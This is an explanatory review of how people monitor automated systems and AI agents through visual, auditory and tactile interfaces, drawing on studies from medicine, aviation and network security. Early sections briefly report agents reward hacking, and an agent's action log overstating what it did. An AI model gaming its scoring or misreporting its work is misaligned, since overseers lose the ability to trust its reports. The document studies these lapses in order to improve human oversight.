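# Sight, Sound, Touch and Text in the Human Monitoring of Automated and AI Systems

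## What overseers monitor, and how information reaches them

An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when an automated system goes wrong and stepping in. Anaesthetists, control-room operators and network administrators have long done this work, and people who hand tasks to AI agents (programs, built on language models, that plan and act without step-by-step instruction) now do it too. Few overseers can inspect the system itself, so they learn its state through an interface such as a screen, a loudspeaker or a vibrating armband. The interface's modality, the sense through which it conveys information, affects what they notice and remember. Text and speech are forms of language rather than modalities, since a person can read or hear the same warning.

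*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who writes a paper while an agent fills a spreadsheet with data for it. If a second agent were collecting references and a third redrawing a chart, the researcher, looking at the paper, could miss any of them finishing, stalling or going wrong in another window. Before building their own interface, Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three specialists in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its ordinary windows and buttons. Twelve of these people did other work while a tool ran on a long or complex task, and some kept switching back with Alt+Tab to check its progress.

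### Results, actions and internals

The researcher could watch the agent's results, its actions or its internals. The results are what the agent delivers, here a column of figures. Its actions are the steps it takes to produce them, such as opening pages, typing in cells and changing files. Its internals are what happens inside it between input and output. These are the values of variables in an ordinary program, and activations in a neural network, the kind of program behind language models. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at intermediate steps. Researchers call a pattern of activations a "feature" when they associate it with a recognisable concept.

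Checking results is the most familiar kind of monitoring, but a bad process can produce a correct result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, point to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how people score it to reach the right output for the wrong reasons. If an agent copied a column of figures from last year's file and the figures had barely changed, an overseer who only glanced at the column would not notice.

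Most agents supply a trace of their actions, a record of plans, stated reasoning and steps that the user can read. A trace is only as useful as it is accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

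The reasoning stated in a trace is text that the model writes, and it can differ from the computation that produced the action. It is easy to mistake for a view of the model's internals. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, and one estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time and that its confident tone hides the error.

Reading internals is harder, though people have done it by ear for small programs. The recordings that accompany Vickers's *Sonification for Process Monitoring* include one from Sonnet, a 1990s system that turned a running program into sound. The program is a faulty bubble sort, which should put a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and a listener can infer from the sound that it has an indexing bug, meaning that it looks at the wrong position in the list. A programmer already knows what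 a list position is, but researchers must first work out what an activation in an AI model stands for, so playing or plotting one achieves little by itself.

Overseers of agents look mainly at results. The developers in the interviews talked most about reviewing finished code. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never set out to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the developers split their work into small tasks that an agent finishes quickly. If so, this habit will work poorly on longer tasks, where, according to the same interviews, a quick scan misses subtle errors.

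### Noticing, identifying, diagnosing, intervening

Overseeing takes four steps: noticing a change, identifying what has changed, diagnosing the cause, and intervening. Suppose the spreadsheet agent gets stuck after one column. The researcher notices that nothing is moving, finds that a reference table is missing, works out that the agent closed it, and reopens it. *Sonification Aesthetics and Listening for Network Situational Awareness* (Vickers, Laing and colleagues, 2014) uses an older division: perceiving events, comprehending them, and projecting what will happen next. That scheme covers what an operator knows but leaves out intervention, which is often the hard part with AI agents.

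An interface can help with one step of monitoring, such as noticing a problem, but not with another, such as diagnosing it. An alarm signals that something adverse has happened and needs an immediate response. Walker and Nees (2011), in *Theory of Sonification*, give the example of a fire alarm. It gets people out of the building but carries no information about the fire's location or severity, so diagnosis requires another source.

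Experiments in medicine put figures on the split. A tactile display conveys information through vibration or pressure on the skin, and the review *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* describes one that Ng and colleagues built into a belt. It could cover four vital signs, with four vibration patterns for each. Fifteen anaesthetists wore it. When they had little else to do they missed 2% of the signals, and when they were busy they missed 17%. Their accuracy in saying what a signal meant hardly moved, from about 97% to about 93%. Nearly all the damage fell on noticing, which a single score for the belt would have hidden. (Ng and colleagues did not compare the belt with an ordinary monitor, so the figures cannot show that it was an improvement.)

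Sound can also be better for noticing a change than for judging a value. Sonification presents data as non-speech sound that changes with the data. The best-known medical example is the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and beeps at a rate that follows the heart rate and a pitch that follows the oxygen level. *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays* (Sanderson, 2006) cites an experiment in which people detected falling oxygen faster with a varying pitch than with a fixed one. It also cites a study in which anaesthetists who judged the oxygen level by pitch consistently overestimated it and underestimated how far it had changed.

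The evidence from AI oversight is newer and thinner, but it shows a similar pattern. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the agent's trace to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old design, by 0.85 of a standard deviation. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but users who find errors faster may still be worse off if they miss just as many and are more confident when they do.

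A fault can be hard to fix even after someone notices it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent that has gone off track does not return to the task when given the right information, so the developer has to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An interface may also require a decision at a point where the user cannot see the fault. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out. It recommends scoring oversight on detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and recovery, whereas designers have tended to count only whether there is an approval button.

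### Sight, hearing and touch as channels

Overseers can see a display only while they are looking at it. If they have several things to watch, they must check them in turn, and they miss whatever happens between looks unless it leaves a visible trace. But visual information can stay in view, so they can scan it and reread it. Sanderson notes that a visual display can show past and present readings side by side, and many variables at once with the relations between them. Dashboards, which gather several indicators of a system's state in one place, depend on all of these properties.

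People can hear a sound whichever way they are facing, and they cannot close their ears as they can their eyes. They can also distinguish sounds that are very close together in time. Brosowsky, in *Sonification and augmented cognition*, gives about five milliseconds as the gap at which people can separate two brief sounds, compared with 35 to 40 milliseconds for sight. But sound does not last, so anyone who wants the previous reading must remember it or have a way to replay it. Everyone else in the room hears it too, which may help a surgical team coordinate but may distract people in an office.

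Sounds are brief, so it matters how quickly a listener can tell what they mean. An earcon is a short abstract sound whose meaning people must learn. Sanderson describes one that plays after each blood pressure cuff reading. It gives tones for the patient's normal values and then for the current ones, with pitch representing pressure. An auditory icon is a short sound that resembles or suggests what it stands for. In *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025), the sound of a person breathing in and out stands for a breathing problem, and the sound of a power saw failing to start stands for a technical fault. An alarm is defined by its purpose rather than its form, so either kind of sound can serve as one.

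Speech needs no such learning, but it takes time and comes one word after another. A screen reader is software that speaks the contents of a visual interface one element at a time. A blind researcher using one to check the agent's spreadsheet hears each cell in turn, while a sighted colleague would see at a glance that half the column is empty.

Touch is private, since only the wearer feels a vibrating sleeve. The wearer cannot shut out the vibration without taking the sleeve off. Like sound, a vibration does not persist, and it carries few distinctions. *Learning Vibes Communication Bandwidth of a Single Wrist Worn Vibrotactile Actuator* cites an estimate of one to two bits for vibration on a fingertip when only one property varies, enough to tell two to four signals apart. Varying frequency, strength and contact area together raised the estimate to between four and five bits. Designers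 can also spread the signals over the body, as Ng and colleagues did with their belt. Brewster and Brown (2004), in *Non-Visual Information Display Using Tactons*, proposed the name "tacton" for a structured tactile message, the counterpart of an icon or an earcon.

These properties depend partly on the device. An earpiece makes sound private, and a head-mounted display keeps a picture in view wherever the wearer turns.

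### Monitoring alongside other work

The researcher with three agents is doing what Vickers and colleagues call peripheral monitoring, which means keeping track of a system while attending mainly to something else. In direct monitoring, the person gives the system their full attention. Jobs that look like direct monitoring often become peripheral. In *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018), an analyst explains that whoever starts to research a suspicious event stops watching for the next one, and would welcome an audible cue at that point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar observation about agents, whose users have to grant permissions, check choices and foresee consequences while pursuing their own goal.

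Working memory and workload both limit how well people monitor a system. Working memory holds and manipulates a small amount of information for a few seconds, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as time pressure and frustration. Edworthy and colleagues deliberately strained working memory. Their 83 volunteers watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one two places back, while also having to say which alarm was sounding. In a dual-task experiment like this, people monitor a system while doing a second task, and researchers score both. The second score shows whether people answer an alarm well only by neglecting their other work.

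### Adapted and purpose-built interfaces

Interfaces that use hearing or touch can be adapted or purpose-built. An adapted interface translates an existing visual tool into sound or touch, as a screen reader does. A purpose-built interface, such as a Geiger counter that clicks when it detects radiation, is designed from the start for a particular sense or monitoring task.

Two tactile displays in the review of wearable devices, both for patient monitoring, differ in whether the design began with the existing screen or with the nurse's needs. Gomes and colleagues arranged their vibrating motors to match the layout of the patient monitor, so that a value on the left of the screen was signaled by a vibration on the left. Cobus and Heuten asked what an intensive-care nurse needs from a silent alarm and chose three patterns, one for each level of urgency, regardless of which vital sign had triggered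 the alarm. The two approaches overlap, since Gomes and colleagues took the layout from the screen but chose the vibrations after testing them on 22 health professionals.

The effect of the sense itself is not easy to test, because changing the modality usually changes the information too. A belt with 16 patterns cannot convey everything a monitor shows. Multiple resource theory gives a reason to expect some effect, since it holds that people draw on partly separate pools of attention for seeing and hearing. Whether purpose-built designs do better than adapted ones is a separate question. An adapted tool lets people use what they already know and talk with colleagues about the same layout, while a new design has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to learn. Results from volunteers in a quiet room may also not hold for an overseer with little attention or memory to spare. Most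 of the evidence on sound and touch comes from hospitals and computer networks, where people often monitor a number with a known safe range, but an agent that has misread its instructions may produce no such number.

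## Choosing which sense should carry the information

Once designers know what an overseer has to notice, they must choose whether to convey it by sight, sound or touch. They usually make that choice using multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed partly from research on voice technology in aircraft cockpits. Most of the evidence for and against the theory comes from studies of people flying, driving or directing air traffic, usually in a simulator. Its relevance to overseeing AI is inferred from those fields.

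### Separate pools of attention

In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens recalls comparing more than 50 studies in which people did two tasks at once. How well they did depended on whether the tasks used the same mental resources. When the tasks used different resources, people could sometimes take on a harder version of one without doing worse at the other. The general pool of mental effort that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 cannot fully explain this result. If attention were only such a pool, making one task harder should worsen performance on the other whenever effort ran short.

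Wickens divides attention along four dimensions. The first is the stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking draw on one pool of attention, while choosing and carrying out an action draw on another. The second is the code, spatial or verbal. Words use the verbal pool whether a person reads or hears them. The third is modality, with separate pools for seeing and hearing, but this split applies only to perception. Once people are thinking about a message, it no longer matters whether they saw or heard it. The fourth separates focal vision, which people use to read text and recognise symbols, from ambient vision, which they use to pick up movement and orientation across the whole visual field. This separation lets a driver glance at the dashboard and stay in lane.

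The more of these pools two tasks share, the more they should interfere. Wickens and his co-workers turned this into a score from 0 to 8. Half of the score measures demand, with each task counting 0 if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The other half counts the dimensions on which the tasks compete.

Suppose a researcher is revising a paper, which is difficult, while following an agent's status, which is easy. The combined demand of the two tasks is 3. If the status arrives as text, the tasks compete on all four dimensions, so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. If the status is spoken, they compete only on stage and code, and the score is 5. If it is a tone, which uses no words, they compete only on stage, and the score is 4.

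In a driving simulator, a version of the score accounted for 98% of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did a second task inside the car. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only nine combinations of road and display. The score did not predict how well drivers kept in lane, partly because they protected their lane keeping at the expense of the in-car task.

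Wickens says that the score can rank two designs but cannot show that either is good enough, and that multiple resource theory matters mainly when people have more to do than they can manage. If an overseer has attention to spare, the theory gives little reason to move information from the screen to a loudspeaker.

The four dimensions leave out touch, which Wickens listed as work still to be done. *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* cites an experiment by Scerra and Brill that supports giving touch its own pool of attentional resources. People counted signals on the skin while doing a second task by sight, hearing or touch. But in *Attentional Resource Allocation in Visuotactile Processing Depends on the Task*, twelve people searched a screen while detecting location cues, and the search harmed their detection of vibrations as much as their detection of visual cues. If sight and touch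 share a pool for judging location, a vibrating belt that points to a faulty machine may still compete for the attention of an overseer who is searching a screen.

### Eye movements and the pull of a sound

People often do better when information is split between senses, but separate pools of attention are only one possible reason. In *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (2001), Ho, Nikolic and Sarter had 32 students direct simulated air traffic on a screen. From time to time, the students also had to count fast pulses, which came as flashing circles, beeps or vibrations on the wrists. The three versions were equally easy when done alone. But students combined counting with air traffic control about 37% of the time when the pulses were beeps or vibrations, and only 16% of the time when they were flashes. When they did both tasks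 at once, they also miscounted the flashes more often.

Separate pools would explain this, but so would eye movement, since students had to look away from the aircraft to see the circles. Ho and colleagues argue that splitting tasks between senses is worth pursuing whichever explanation is right. The difference still matters to a designer, because if eye movement is the problem, moving a status display closer to the overseer's work might solve it without adding sound.

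The third possibility, auditory preemption, is that a sound pulls attention away from whatever a person is doing. It predicts a faster response to the sound but worse performance on the main task, whereas multiple resource theory predicts that both tasks will improve. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt tested these two predictions in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (2005). Their 36 volunteers used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for steering, and said phone numbers aloud as soon as they heard or saw them. The visual numbers appeared on top of the tracking display or up to 45 degrees away from it.

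People began answering after 0.90 seconds when the numbers appeared right next to the tracking display, and after 0.62 seconds when they heard the numbers. However, their tracking error during the reply was 10% larger when they heard the numbers. Eye movement could not explain the slower visual response, because printing the numbers directly over the target made no difference. The extra tracking error did not grow with longer numbers, which suggests that the onset of the sound, rather than the effort of remembering the digits, pulled attention away.

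Part of this result reversed once the visual numbers were 15 degrees away, and sound was then better for both tasks. Fifteen degrees is about 16 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres from the eyes. A status line beside the paragraph an overseer is editing might therefore disturb the work less than a spoken message, but the same line on a second monitor might disturb it more.

Eye movement cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, participants did a visual or auditory task and dealt with a visual or auditory interruption. Awareness of the traffic was lowest when both were visual, at 50.25, but the next lowest score came when both were auditory, where nobody had to look from one display to another. The better of the two mixed pairings scored 74.5. (Two sounds can mask each other, so this does not prove that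 hearing has its own pool of attention.)

*Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 29 studies of people steering simulated vehicles. Combining many studies should make its results less dependent on any one odd experiment. Sound improved performance on the interrupting task but generally did not improve steering. Designers can therefore reasonably expect quicker responses to a sound, but have little reason to promise that the main task will benefit. *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) reports three more meta-analyses, by some of the same researchers, on the effect of an interruption's modality.

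Researchers still dispute whether sound harms the main task. In *Simple Auditory and Visual Interruptions of a Continuous Visual Tracking Task*, Nees and Sampsell (2021) tested 62 people with plain tones and icons, and the icons disrupted tracking more. Each interruption disturbed tracking for about a second and a half. Zhou and Xue found that visual and auditory interruptions disrupted a visual task about equally.

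Sceptics attribute preemption, the apparent tendency of sound to draw attention away from other tasks, to startle, the effort of speaking a reply, or the social pressure to answer another person. The effort of speaking cannot easily explain the phone-number experiment, since people spoke the numbers in both conditions. But a plain tone evidently need not disrupt a task more than an icon does, so designers should not assume that preemption always occurs with sound.

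An alarm can also fail in the opposite way, by going unnoticed. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes the 1972 Eastern Airlines crash in the Everglades. The pilots were so absorbed in a landing-gear fault that they were unaware of an audible alert that they were about to hit the ground.

False alarms make any alert more disruptive. In a dissertation on automated aids that warn of conflicts, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. An overseer who hears a chime at every harmless pause may do the main work less well, even if they respond to each chime quickly.

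All these experiments are imperfect guides to AI oversight. Most used tracking or traffic control as the main task, where a moment's neglect immediately produces an error. People who oversee AI agents are often reading and writing at the same time. Speech would then compete with their work for verbal resources, and an interruption might make them lose their train of thought, which a tracking score would not measure.

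### Adding a sense and replacing one

The evidence for adding vibration to a visual warning is much stronger than the evidence for replacing the warning with vibration. In a 2006 meta-analysis, people performed better with visual and tactile feedback together than with visual feedback alone (g = 0.38). Here g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.38 means that the average person with both kinds of feedback would outperform about 65% of those with only visual feedback. Under high workload g rose to 0.84, which corresponds to about 80%, and with several tasks at once it was 0.77. This fits multiple resource theory, which predicts the greatest benefit when people are overloaded. Another 2006 meta-analysis, of 43 studies, found that adding sound or touch to visual feedback improved performance overall.

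These figures apply when vibration is added to a picture. A person who has both can use whichever is clearer, or notice the vibration and then read the picture. Replacing the picture with vibration removes both options.

Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) reviewed 45 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance*. Vibration improved performance when researchers added it to a task or to existing visual cues. When it replaced visual cues, it worked for alerts but not for directions.

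The amount of information probably explains much of the difference. An alert conveys only that something has happened, which takes one bit, while indicating one of eight directions takes three. The wearer of a vibrating belt also has to tell neighbouring motors apart and translate a place on the body into a place in the world, whereas an arrow on a screen can appear next to the thing it points to.

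Touch can still work for directions. Elliott, Mortimer and Skinner (2019), in *Tactile Displays for Soldier Systems*, report that vibrating belts can outperform visual displays for soldiers navigating on foot under heavy mental and visual workload. The signal is easy to interpret, since a buzz on the left means turn left, and the soldiers need their eyes for the ground. Elliott and colleagues also cite a review of 64 studies in which tactile cues were particularly helpful as an addition. That review is not fully independent of the one by Prewett and colleagues, because Elliott and Coovert worked on both.

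The benefit of adding another sense to an alarm can depend heavily on when the alarm comes. In *Optimizing Multimodal Alarm Design for Attention Allocation in Discrete Monitoring Tasks*, Cun, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people a simulated take-off with a list of routine steps and an occasional alarm. The alarm was a flashing display, a spoken warning or a combination, sometimes with vibration on the wrist. When it came just after a routine step late in the take-off, 16 of the 22 missed the flashing display on its own, but nobody missed any of the other alarms. Cun and colleagues suggest that people had relaxed after finishing the step. Only two people missed the flash at an earlier, quieter moment. Nobody missed it in the two busiest conditions, so testing the visual alarm only on busy operators would not have revealed the problem.

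Using more senses did not always help. In one condition, the alarm coincided with a spoken callout that people were used to answering at once, but they had been told to deal with the alarm first. With the spoken alarm alone, 20 of the 22 did so, compared with 14 for the flash and 13 for speech plus vibration. The overall difference between the six alarms was not statistically reliable, so these counts are only a reason not to assume that every added channel improves judgement.

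Two other experiments gave mixed results on touch. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people looked for targets on several screens, and those given sound and vibration together did substantially better than those given no extra cue. But in *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, adding sound to a visual warning helped drivers take over from the automation sooner, while adding vibration did not. Drivers who felt the vibration also moved their eyes more during the takeover, possibly because they were looking for whatever it referred to.

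In the 29 vehicle studies, Wickens and colleagues found that presenting the same message in both sound and sight helped people notice alerts, locate things and understand verbal messages accurately, but slowed their replies to verbal messages, perhaps because they checked the text against the speech. For an AI agent, a short tone with a written explanation might avoid this delay, because there would be no speech to check against the text.

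### When sight does better

*Utilizing XR Technology to Deliver Information to Participants* (Athamnah, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against moving information away from vision. Participants wore a headset, headphones and a muscle-stimulating suit while dealing with simulated vehicles and drones. Each cue gave one of two possible answers about what something was, where it was or when it would happen. The analysis is preliminary and covers 18 people, so each average for a cue in one sense comes from six people.

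With one cue at a time, people were right 96% of the time for visual cues and 87% for either sound or touch cues. They answered visual cues in 1.21 seconds, touch cues in 1.51 and sound cues in 1.99. With three cues at once, after training, accuracy was 95% for visual cues, 88% for sound cues and 83% for touch cues.

This is a fair test of how quickly people understand a cue, and they understood visual cues fastest. But it doesn't test peripheral monitoring well, because participants had no other visual task and were waiting for the cue, whereas someone overseeing agents may be looking elsewhere when it comes. The suit may also have been at a disadvantage, since the ethics board capped its stimulation at 20% of the maximum.

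Some results differ from the averages in ways that matter for design. People told left from right by touch in 0.77 seconds without an error, slightly faster than by sight. They could tell front from behind by ear only 67% of the time when they first heard the cue. Their accuracy in telling above from below by ear rose from 75% at first to 100% in the final session. Two directions that are hard to tell apart by ear at first may become easy with practice, so a first trial can make a sound seem less useful than it would be to a practiced listener.

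Arroyo and Selker's *Interruptions* compared heat, smell, sound, vibration and light as ways to interrupt someone. The differences between people were much larger than those between modalities, and depended on how much experience people had with each modality. This supports letting overseers choose or adjust their own alerts, though a team that shares a room or hands over shifts also needs signals that everyone understands.

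### Watching six agents by eye or by ear

The value of a sound also depends on how people would monitor without it. An overseer might write reports while six agents work, glancing at one agent each minute in a fixed order and so checking each agent every six minutes. If faults begin at random times and stay visible, the overseer sees them after three minutes on average and six at most. If the overseer recognises a fault on only 80% of looks, the average delay rises to four and a half minutes.

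The glances take time as well. *Executive Control* cites an experiment in which pilots lost more than a second when they switched between two simulated drones. If a glance takes four seconds and the switches there and back take one second each, sixty glances an hour take six minutes. The overseer also has to remember to look, and people are more likely to miss or delay a task that no signal announces.

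Now suppose a program plays a tone when it detects a fault, and the overseer is looking at the right agent ten seconds after the fault began. For the faults it catches, this is 18 times faster than an average wait of three minutes. But if the program misses one fault in five and the overseer has stopped checking, those faults may surface only when someone reviews the finished work, say an hour later. The average delay becomes:

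0.8 × 10 seconds + 0.2 × 60 minutes ≈ 12 minutes

That is four times the delay from glancing. With these numbers, the tone alone would do better only if the program caught more than 95% of faults.

The overseer could instead keep the tone and glance half as often, so that each agent gets a look every 12 minutes. Faults that the program misses then wait six minutes on average, assuming the overseer recognises them on the first look:

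0.8 × 10 seconds + 0.2 × 6 minutes = 80 seconds

The average delay is less than half what it was with glancing alone, and the glances take three minutes an hour instead of six. Most of the gain comes from automatic detection, which would work just as well with a flashing icon if the overseer always saw it. Sound helps when the overseer would have missed the flash, as most of the volunteers did at one point in the take-off experiment. The calculation assumes that a program can recognise the fault.

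### Matching the information to a sense

An alert needs to reach someone who is looking elsewhere, and the explanation needs to stay available until that person has time for it. *Executive Control* notes that people manage their tasks better when complex information comes as lasting visual text, because they can leave it and return without remembering it all. Many oversight displays will therefore need to use more than one sense, with a sound to announce a problem and text on a screen to describe it.

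For an overseer whose main work is on a screen, these are reasonable starting points. All the evidence comes from other fields.

| Information | Sense to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: something has happened | Sound or vibration, with a visual record | Prewett and colleagues found that vibration could replace visual alerts; Cun and colleagues found that people sometimes missed a purely visual one |
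| Direction: where to look or go | Sight, with vibration added if the eyes are busy | Mixed: vibration did not replace visual directions in the review by Prewett and colleagues, but Elliott and colleagues report successes with soldiers on foot |
| Trend: a value is rising or falling | Changing sound, alongside a graph | Sanderson cites faster detection of falling blood oxygen with a varying pitch |
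| Exact value | Sight | Sanderson cites anaesthetists who misjudged oxygen levels by pitch |
| Structure: how parts or steps relate | Sight | No direct test; a diagram stays in view and shows several relations at once |
| Explanation: why something happened | Sight, as lasting text | *Executive Control* reports better task switching with visual text; no direct test with explanations of faults |

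## Encoding a running process in sound or touch

Designers usually turn a process into sound by parameter mapping, which ties each variable to a property of sound such as pitch, loudness, rhythm or timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note). They can also tie variables to the strength and timing of a vibration and its place on the body. The evidence on how well this works comes from factories, hospitals, cockpits and computer networks, mostly in simulation. The experiment closest to a test with AI systems used a simulated team of semi-autonomous robots.

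### From variables to sounds

Poret, Semal and Desainte-Catherine (2023), in *A Perceptual Study of Sound Ecology in Peripheral Sonification*, designed sounds for people who run a metal 3D printer. The printer melts wire with an electric current and builds up a part in layers. The noise and flashes make it unpleasant to stand beside. They chose five quantities that show whether a print is going well, and gave each a limit or a target with a tolerance. The sensors were still in development, so they used simulated logs to generate the sounds. In their first design, an operator would hear the following:

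| Quantity | Normal range | Sound when normal | Sound when abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the molten pool | 4 mm ± 10% | A quiet three-note figure, with 1.5 seconds between notes | The notes come faster and louder |
| Height of the molten pool | 3 mm ± 10% | The same figure, starting on the C above middle C | The figure moves higher and gets louder |
| Height of the part | Within 1.5 mm of the current layer | A quiet, steady drone | The drone rises or falls and gets louder |
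| Temperature of the molten pool | 2,000°C ± 10% | Silence | Boiling water or crackling ice |
| Temperature of the part | Up to 600°C | Silence | One violent sizzle |

Heat and cold have familiar sounds, so the temperature sounds are auditory icons. Width and height have none, so Poret and colleagues used abstract musical changes. An operator can tell from the drone whether the part is too tall or too short, but the three-note figure rises as the error in the pool's height grows in either direction, so the operator has to look at a screen to see whether the pool is too high or too low.

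Using silence to represent a normal temperature keeps the soundscape uncluttered, but a broken sensor is also silent. The drone avoids this problem because an operator who expects to hear it can notice when it stops.

### Calculating the pitch

Pitch is the usual choice for a changing value. Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024), in *The Ballad of the Bots*, cite a review of 179 publications in which it was by far the most common property of sound for carrying data. People hear equal ratios of frequency, rather than equal differences, as equal steps in pitch. Going from 220 to 440 Hz sounds like the same step, an octave, as going from 440 to 880 Hz. If equal changes in the process are to sound equal, the mapping has to be logarithmic:

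f = f_low × (f_high / f_low)^((x − x_low) / (x_high − x_low))

Here x is the current value, x_low and x_high are the ends of the range the sound covers, and f_low and f_high are the frequencies at those ends.

Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at 80°C, and anything from 78 to 82°C is normal. The designer uses two octaves, from 220 to 880 Hz, to cover 60 to 100°C. The target of 80°C then gives 440 Hz, and at 85°C the frequency is:

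220 × 4^(25/40) ≈ 523 Hz

That is three semitones above the target. (A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, and an octave has 12.) Any other 5°C rise raises the pitch by the same amount. If the designer had spaced the frequencies evenly instead, the pitch would rise by 5.5 semitones from 60 to 65°C but by only 1.7 from 95 to 100°C, so it would change least when the reactor was hottest.

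Even in the logarithmic version, the upper limit of 82°C sounds only 1.2 semitones above the target, which a busy listener with no reference note could easily miss. Covering only 70 to 90°C would double the difference to 2.4 semitones, but the pitch could not represent temperatures above 90°C, so an alarm would have to cover them. The designer could also hold the pitch steady from 78 to 82°C and make it jump at either limit. The listener would then notice when the reactor left its normal range but get no warning beforehand.

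When sound encodes several variables, each variable needs a property of sound that listeners won't confuse with the others. In one design, Simmons and colleagues used pitch for radiation, the speed of pulses in a hissing noise for flammable gas, and a tone that went from dull to bright for temperature. They reserved loudness for distance, so a robot far from the listener sounded faint.

### Continuous sounds, alerts and clutter

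A continuous sound changes with the value it tracks, while a discrete alert plays only when the value crosses a set limit. Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues (2025), in *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, prefer continuous sound for heart monitoring because listeners can hear a dangerous change as it develops, and because automatic classifiers tend to give false alarms. They turned simulated heart traces into sound and asked 44 medical students to classify them. In 660 judgements, the students never confused a healthy trace with one that showed a heart attack. When they also had to identify the type and severity of the attack, they were right 82% of the time. The students were listening closely, so these results do not show how much a busy ambulance crew would hear.

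In *Sonification in security operations centres*, one analyst preferred sounds made from network traffic over a repeated alert because the sounds could indicate that something new had happened. Others worried that listening would disturb their main task, or that the task would stop them from hearing the sounds properly.

Sounds can also mask one another. Poret and colleagues avoided combinations such as heavy rain and boiling water, which people confuse when they cannot see the source, and gave their musical sounds separate pitch ranges. They then ran an online experiment to test whether all the sounds should belong to one theme. People copied rows of Xs and Os while listening for abnormal sounds. Forty-three people had heard the mixed set in the table, and new groups heard an all-musical set (15 people) or an all-natural set with dripping water and birdsong (16 people).

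People detected abnormal sounds best with the mixed set, slightly less well with the musical set, and worst with the natural set. But the natural sounds seemed less intrusive, and people who heard them did better at copying. Perhaps less intrusive sounds are also easier to ignore. Detection also depended on the individual sounds within each set. A duck or crow breaking into the birdsong was much easier to detect than a change in the drone, but a change in the dripping water was harder to detect than a change in the three-note figure.

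### A forest soundscape for a factory

Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016), in *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, tested whether continuous sound guides attention better than alerts. The 18 participants' main task was to solve simple arithmetic problems. At the same time, they looked after a simulated production line, supplying material, clearing finished products and maintaining the machines.

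Everyone worked under three conditions: a visual display alone, the display with sound alerts, and the display with a continuous forest soundscape. According to Bielefeld University's *the sound of chirping birds*, the soundscape gives each station its own sound, which grows louder when, for example, finished products start to back up there. A worker can then clear them before the line has to stop.

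Participants monitored the line significantly better with the soundscape than with alerts or the display alone, but *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016) lists several measures on which the conditions did not differ significantly. Participants typically refilled the input store when it was 25% full with the display alone, 21% with alerts and 17% with the soundscape. They emptied the output store when it was about 68% full under all three conditions. One machine had already stopped before they serviced it in 4 of 65 cases with the display alone, 3 of 61 with alerts and 1 of 56 with the soundscape, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

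The arithmetic scores did not differ significantly either. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Condition | Problems solved | Deviation from the correct answer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 131.2 ± 31.9 | 0.0098 ± 0.0080 | −0.10 ± 1.66 |
| Display and alerts | 127.0 ± 31.4 | 0.0070 ± 0.0078 | 0.14 ± 1.62 |
| Display and soundscape | 124.9 ± 28.5 | 0.0079 ± 0.0051 | −0.04 ± 1.34 |

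This is encouraging, but the soundscape may still have hurt people's arithmetic. They solved about 5% fewer problems with it than with the display alone, and an experiment with 18 people cannot rule out a real loss of that size. Arithmetic scores with the display alone were also significantly lower when that condition came last, possibly because people had to keep switching their attention between the two tasks.

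It is also unclear whether people in the best condition heard alerts as well as the soundscape. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe the condition as the visual display with the soundscape, but Hildebrandt's 2017 thesis, *Combining visualization and sonification techniques*, describes the successful version as a combination of display, alerts and soundscape. If the condition did include alerts, the experiment supports adding a soundscape to alerts but provides little evidence about replacing them.

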